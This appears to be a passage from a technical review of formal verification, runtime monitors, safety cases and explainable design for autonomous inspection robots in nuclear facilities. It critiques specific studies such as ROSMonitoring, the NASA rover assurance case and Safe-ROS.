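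The clash also matters when a developer replaces a node. The team presents being able to do this as an advantage of contracts. They wrote a second agent in Dafny and proved it against its own version of the same rules. The Dafny agent returns a list of commands, which at waypoint 7 can contain both "inspect" and "move to the entrance". The property the team checked for the Gwendolen agent allows it to leave without inspecting. Two agents verified against the same contract could therefore behave differently in dangerous radiation.

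The contract needs only a small repair. The inspect rule should apply when the status is green, and the leave rule should let the rover inspect its last waypoint first. These errors in the contract don't mean that the Jackal's software is faulty. But the team would have had to fix them before going further if they had used a tool to translate the contract into the checked properties, or to test whether the contract's guarantees can all hold at once.

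### Monitors as a safety net

Finally, Vanda turns each contract's guarantees into a monitor. The monitors run in ROSMonitoring, which members of the same group built and, according to Autonomy and Verification, used in several RAIN scenarios. A monitor is an extra ROS node that reads the messages on chosen topics and passes them to a separate program, the oracle, which checks them against the formal property. For the inspect rule, every message must satisfy at least one of three conditions: the rover is not at the waypoint, it has already inspected the waypoint, or the command is to inspect it.

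ROSMonitoring can either log messages or filter out bad ones before they reach their destination. In *ROSMonitoring*, Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues used a filter on a simulated Mars rover to block commands for turns so fast that the rover might roll over. The monitors for the waste store only log messages and publish a warning when they detect a violation. The team had to make the Agent publish some of its internal beliefs because a monitor can check only what appears on a topic.

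The team timed the Jackal with and without monitors, averaging over 30 runs, and found a negligible difference. In these runs the rover met dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and went back to the entrance, so they seem to cover only part of the route. Monitors may slow busier robots more. In a stress test with ten nodes, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no effect at 1,000 messages a second. At 5,000, a single monitor added about 270% to the running time, while ten monitors sharing the work added about 9%. At 10,000 messages a second, even ten monitors could not keep up.

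Any mistake in a contract carries over to the monitor generated from it. The monitor for the inspect rule has no exception for danger, so it would report a violation when the rover rightly left an uninspected waypoint because of an orange reading. Operators who see such false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Vanda also generates monitors for guarantees but not for assumptions, because the derivation already shows that most assumptions follow from another node's guarantee, and the team considers monitoring both to be duplicate work. That reasoning doesn't cover assumptions about the outside world. If a broken detector sent a reading of −5, the sensor program would classify it as green, because −5 is below 120. The contract guarantees nothing about negative readings, so the monitor wouldn't report a violation and the rover would carry on. The team lists monitors for such assumptions as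 future work, and they should probably be the first priority for a nuclear robot.

### How far the method reaches

The team acknowledges other restrictions. They have tried the complete method only in simulation, and they apply the proof rules by hand. Contracts cannot depend on each other in a circle. Each node takes one input at a time and produces at most one output, which must remain available until the next node needs it. The monitors work only with topics, although many ROS robots also use services, in which one node sends a request and waits for a reply. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) extended the monitoring tool to services, but RCL and Vanda do not support them yet.

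To find out how widely the method might apply, the team reviewed 56 papers from their earlier survey. They judged that the method would suit the systems in 20, only three of which involved verifying ROS nodes. Another 20 concerned swarms or other systems with an unspecified number of similar parts, which the rules cannot handle. When the team tried the rules on a NASA inspection rover that does not use ROS, they could derive that the rover recharges fully when required, but not that it never runs out of battery.

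Cardoso and colleagues argue that using several verification methods on each component gives more confidence than using one, and that a proof about a model is not automatically stronger evidence than a test of the real code. This is their reply to a possible objection that the evidence for the whole system is only as good as its weakest check, so a proof about one node adds little if the next has only had a code review.

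Farrell and colleagues had earlier tried to quantify this. They listed four nodes and three kinds of check (testing, simulation and formal methods) and found that nine of the twelve combinations were feasible, so they reported 75% confidence. Cardoso and colleagues kept a similar table but sensibly dropped the score, in which a careless test counted as much as a thorough proof.

The argument for using several methods is sound, but the team only partly followed it for the waste store. They used different methods on different nodes, and most nodes had just one before deployment. By the 2019 count, the design-time checks would fill three of the twelve boxes (25%), since code review is not among the three kinds. The monitors could provide a second check on every node. The timing runs included a dangerous reading at waypoint 7, close to the case in which the Agent's rules clash, but the team reports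 how long those runs took, not what the monitors found.

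## How can verification results support a safety case?

The checks on the waste-store rover included a code review, simulations and proofs about individual nodes. An inspector would still have to ask what the results mean for the safety of people and the plant. To use a proof as evidence, a developer has to link a hazard to a requirement that addresses it, a formal version of that requirement, a verification result and a claim in the safety case.

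*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, 2021), a joint study with NASA, made these connections for an inspection rover. The rover explores a square indoor grid, drives to places that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. The team invented it as a general example, not a nuclear deployment or an actual mission, although some of them had worked on nuclear robots before.

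### One requirement, from hazard to claim

The team identified 25 hazards and wrote 28 requirements. They used AdvoCATE to record the hazards and build the assurance case, and FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) to turn requirements into logic. CoCoSim translated the rover's design for the model checker Kind2, and the team used Event-B for proofs about the route planner.

| Step | The rover's battery |
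|---|---|
| Hazard | The rover runs out of battery, which could mean losing it |
| Requirement | R1: the rover shall not run out of battery |
| Formal property | H(battery > 0) |
| Result | Kind2 proved the property in under 20 seconds |
| Claim | The navigation system will not cause the rover to run out of battery |

To derive requirement R1 from the hazard, the team first planned how to prevent the hazard. They fixed the charging station's position so that the rover can always estimate whether it has enough charge to get there. They then wrote R1 in FRET's restricted English as "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0". FRET translated this into a formula, in which H means "at every moment so far".

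The property holds because the rover checks its charge before each trip. Let *b* be the remaining charge, *c₁* the charge needed to reach the next goal, and *c₂* the charge needed to get from that goal to the charger. The rover sets off only if *b* ≥ *c₁* + *c₂*, so when it arrives it still has at least *c₂* and can reach the charger. Kind2 could derive R1 from the contracts of just two components, the battery monitor and the interface that carries out the plans.

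This reasoning depends on the estimates of *c₁* and *c₂*. An ageing battery or a rough floor could make a trip use more charge than the model assumes, and the proof would no longer apply. The team therefore added a rule that the rover must abort and return to the charger if its consumption breaks the assumptions.

In the assurance case, the proof of R1 needs support from four further claims:

- The formal property correctly captures the English requirement.
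- The results from CoCoSim are trustworthy.
- The versions of the design in the different tools are consistent.
- The result for R1 is valid for this design, given what it assumes about other components.

Most of this argument concerns whether the proof can be trusted. The team relied on people for much of it because only a manual review could confirm that the restricted English matched the original requirement. They also compared versions of the design by hand where no tool could do so. Manual comparison is slower than a formal translation between tools, but it lets a developer combine methods for which no translation exists.

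### Where the model checker ran out of time

Another requirement, R3, was that the rover should visit every reachable heat point. This was much harder to check because Kind2 had to unroll a loop between two components many times. On a poster about the study, Bourbouh and colleagues report that checking R3 took 9.08 hours on a 4 by 4 grid and had not finished after two days on a 5 by 5 grid. Checking R1 took about four seconds on the larger grid. The rule for choosing the hottest unvisited point as the next goal was also proved only on grids up to 4 by 4.

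The team used Event-B for the planner because theorem proving does not have to explore every state. Their model describes a generic planner and does not list the grid's obstacles or heat points. They could therefore prove a statement about all plans at once:

∀ *p*, *x* · *p* ∈ PlanSet ∧ *x* ∈ *p* ⇒ *x* ∉ Obs

The Event-B proof shows that no plan includes a location with an obstacle, whatever the size of the grid. The proof is about an abstract planner, so someone would still have to show that the rover's actual planner behaves the same way. Event-B did not help with R3, which remained proved only for small grids.

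*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) lists six requirements in the Event-B model. Four are axioms, which the prover assumes, and two are invariants, which it must prove. The invariants are that plans avoid obstacles and that the rover picks the shortest plan. A safety case should therefore list the four axioms as assumptions for someone to check.

The team also could not prove that the whole rover never hits anything, because they had no model of its vision system. A planner that avoids every known obstacle can still send the rover into one that the cameras missed. Bourbouh and colleagues call their safety case an interim version, since nobody had built the full system.

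### An example safety case for a nuclear robot

The rover study includes little about what a nuclear site would expect to accompany such a proof. In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) describe an example safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a storage pond for spent nuclear fuel. Farrell was not an author. RAIN funded the work, and ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on the safety case.

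Its main claim is that the robot is adequately safe. To support this, the licence holder has to:

- compare the robot with other ways of doing the job and justify the choice
- identify and analyse the hazards
- derive safety requirements from them
- show that the design meets those requirements
- use the robot within a safety management system
- comply with standards and good practice

Anderson and Dennis analyse one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. Based on experience of similar environments, they estimate that the possible radiation dose is below 2 millisieverts, though a real safety case would use the site's own analysis. They propose two ways to control the hazard, which place very different requirements on the autonomous software.

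One safeguard is a ring of "cat's whiskers" around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The safety argument then depends on a simple device, and the autonomous software only has to be good enough not to trip it constantly. Frequent trips would wear out the parts and might tempt an operator to disable the device. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that this approach could work now, but the robot can only stop, even when steering away would be better.

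If a robot's safety depends on an agent that follows explicit rules and takes evasive action, the autonomous software is part of the safety claim. The licence holder then has to show that the software meets standards and estimate how often it will fail. The developer also has to verify it from the requirements to the hardware. A proof would help with showing that the software meets standards and with verifying it, but it would not supply a failure rate.

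Anderson and Dennis do not think anyone can yet make a safety claim for the robot's learned image classifier. They therefore add a conventional collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, and let either trigger the evasive action, so the robot can still react to a wall that the classifier misses. The classifier can also cause unnecessary manoeuvres, so the developer would have to show that those are safe too. If the agent takes too long, a timer could trigger a complete stop.

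The example has several placeholders where a real robot would need documents. It also depends on tools that were not ready. AJPF is academic software, and it relies on Java, which is not a safety-critical real-time language. Anderson and Dennis knew of no model checker that could both work on program code and handle time limits. They say a developer should always prefer the simplest effective protection. A developer would therefore have to show, in the comparison of options, that the agent offers something the whiskers can't.

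### Safe-ROS: a separate component that can stop the robot

In Safe-ROS, published in November 2025, Benjumea and colleagues try part of the agent-based approach on the Scout Mini. They separate the robot's ordinary navigation software from a safety system, which contains the stopping agent with the 5 cm rule.

They also added a node between the route planner and the wheels. It normally passes on the planner's speed commands unchanged, but after a stop signal from the agent, it replaces them with zero speed. This is a good design because nobody has to verify the whole planner to check that a stop signal takes priority over it.

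#### What the team proved

The team wrote the stopping rule in FRET and checked this version of it on the agent's code with AJPF:

G(B(too close) → F B(stopped))

B means "the agent believes" and F means "eventually". Whenever the agent believes that it is too close to something, it will eventually believe that it has stopped. The original requirement includes the word "immediately", but AJPF cannot express that, so the result sets no deadline, as in the waste-store contracts. The agent adds the belief "stopped" itself, straight after sending the stop command, so the property doesn't show that the wheels have stopped.

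The paper's model of the surroundings has a further problem. To explore different situations, the team's code randomly gives the agent the belief that it has stopped, but the printed code never gives it the belief that it is too close. If nothing else in the full program does so, the left side of the formula is never true, and the property would hold even for an agent that did nothing. This doesn't suggest that the agent is faulty, since its only plan is short enough to check by reading. But the team should first use the model checker to look for a run in which the agent believes it is too close. If there is no such run, the result is worthless as evidence.

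The team wrote a Dafny model of the added node's Python program. Dafny automatically proved that every speed command the model outputs after a stop request is zero, and that commands otherwise pass through unchanged.

In this model, a stop request only sets a flag, and the zero-speed command goes out only when the planner sends its next command. If the planner crashed before then, the verified logic would not send the zero-speed command. The motors may have their own timeout, but the safety case would need evidence of that. The model also keeps the robot stopped until it receives an explicit "false" message, while Benjumea and colleagues describe a robot that moves again once stop signals cease. Either the Python program has a feature the model lacks, or the description is wrong.

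#### What the team tested

In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent had to stop the robot so often that the team changed the planner's settings to keep its routes out of unsafe areas. The agent still stepped in several more times. These interventions show that the planner needed supervision, but also that it placed frequent demands on the safety system, which Anderson and Dennis warn against.

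In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The tests show that the prototype works, but the team does not report the number of runs or the distances at which the robot stopped, so a licence holder could not use the results to estimate a failure rate or a stopping distance.

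The safety system and the navigation software also share a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two in a final version. They accept that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's current job. The case for an agent will be stronger once it does something a cut-off can't, such as guiding the robot back to a door, which they plan as future work.

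### Why people may want explanations as well

If a robot abandons its route, the operator needs to know why before deciding whether to let it continue. A proof that the agent always obeys its rules doesn't show which rule applied. Inspectors who can't read temporal logic also can't easily tell whether the proved property is the one they care about. In its work for ONR, Adelard lists limited explainability among the challenges of assuring AI.

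*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that lets a robot answer such questions. The decision-making agent and an "Explainer" sit together in a central unit, and both receive all of the system's information. Other parts of the robot may still communicate directly, but they must send a copy of each message to the central unit. The Explainer records what the sensors reported, what the agent believed as a result, and which plan it chose.

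In one example, a rover in a nuclear waste store detects an obstacle on its way to waypoint B and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the Explainer can trace the decision back through the plan and the belief to the sensor reading. It could also show an image of the supposed obstacle. The image matters because the explanation depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong, and a person might see that the "obstacle" is a shadow.

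An inspector might instead ask why the robot can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The Explainer would have the agent try out the instruction internally, without moving, and report which rule blocks it. This lets someone with no training in logic test a safety rule directly. Each question covers only one situation, though, so it complements a proof that covers all of them. Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest translating the verified properties back into ordinary language so the people who set the requirements can check them.

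The 2022 paper presents a design and leaves its implementation to later work, so it gives no evidence that operators would trust such a robot more or make better decisions with it. More trust is also not always safer. Luckcuck and colleagues cite research in which explanations compensated for mildly undesirable behaviour by an agent. That effect may be welcome in a household robot, but in a nuclear store it could lead an operator to excuse a fault they should report.

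How useful an explanation is also depends on who is asking and when. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend involving representatives of everyone who will rely on the explanations, and giving less detail in an emergency. They cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, of which explanations people prefer. In one, people may have preferred explanations that mentioned the robot's goal only because those were longer and more detailed.

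*Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022) reports an interview study that Taylor, Jay and colleagues carried out without Farrell. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the researchers presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Farrell lists a later nuclear case study, *Eliciting Explainability Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025), which she wrote with Taylor, Luckcuck and three others. It is sensible to start with such studies, since a developer has to know which questions people will ask before deciding what the Explainer should record.

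### What if the model or the requirement is wrong?

The main objection to using verification results in a safety case is that a proof about a model establishes nothing about the robot if the model is wrong, and is of little use if the requirement is wrong. The Safe-ROS proofs show how easily a model can differ from the program it represents. Researchers in this field mainly respond to the objection by tracing the requirements, monitoring the running robot, and testing it physically.

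The first step in tracing a requirement is to write it precisely. FRET helps by showing the writer a diagram and an explanation of what each sentence means in logic. Bourbouh and colleagues found that requirements that had looked simple raised many questions when they tried to write them this way.

If a requirement leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", which the writer may not have intended. By Farrell and colleagues' count, 13 of the rover's 28 requirements used "always", while another 13 used "eventually" or gave no timing. "Eventually" is reasonable for reaching a goal, but it would be far too weak for avoiding obstacles, because a single safe moment would satisfy the requirement. Reviewers should look closely at any safety requirement with no stated timing.

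FRET also lets users link a detailed requirement to the broader one it came from, and 25 of the rover's requirements have such a link. The tool does not check that the two requirements are related. Farrell and colleagues suggest making these links formal in future, but even formal links could not reveal a hazard that nobody had listed.

The links between verification results and the safety case also have to remain valid when the robot changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes regenerating the assurance argument whenever the models or verification results change, and illustrates this with a nuclear inspection robot. This would help keep the safety case from relying on a proof about an outdated design, but it would not show that the new model is accurate.

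Monitoring and physical tests can find errors of that kind. The best evidence in Farrell's own work comes from a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Her team wrote 20 requirements for software that was almost finished, proved some properties in Dafny, and ran monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed. The monitors exposed mistakes in the requirements, which the team then corrected. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues add that the monitors could detect faults the team had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation could run into the limits of real hardware.

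These results support using all three replies together, but they come from a laboratory arm, not a robot in a radioactive building. If radiation damaged the Scout Mini's laser scanner, the navigation software, the stopping agent and any monitor using the same readings could all miss the same drum. The proofs would still be valid because they start from the agent's beliefs. The robot would need a second, independent sensor to deal with this fault.
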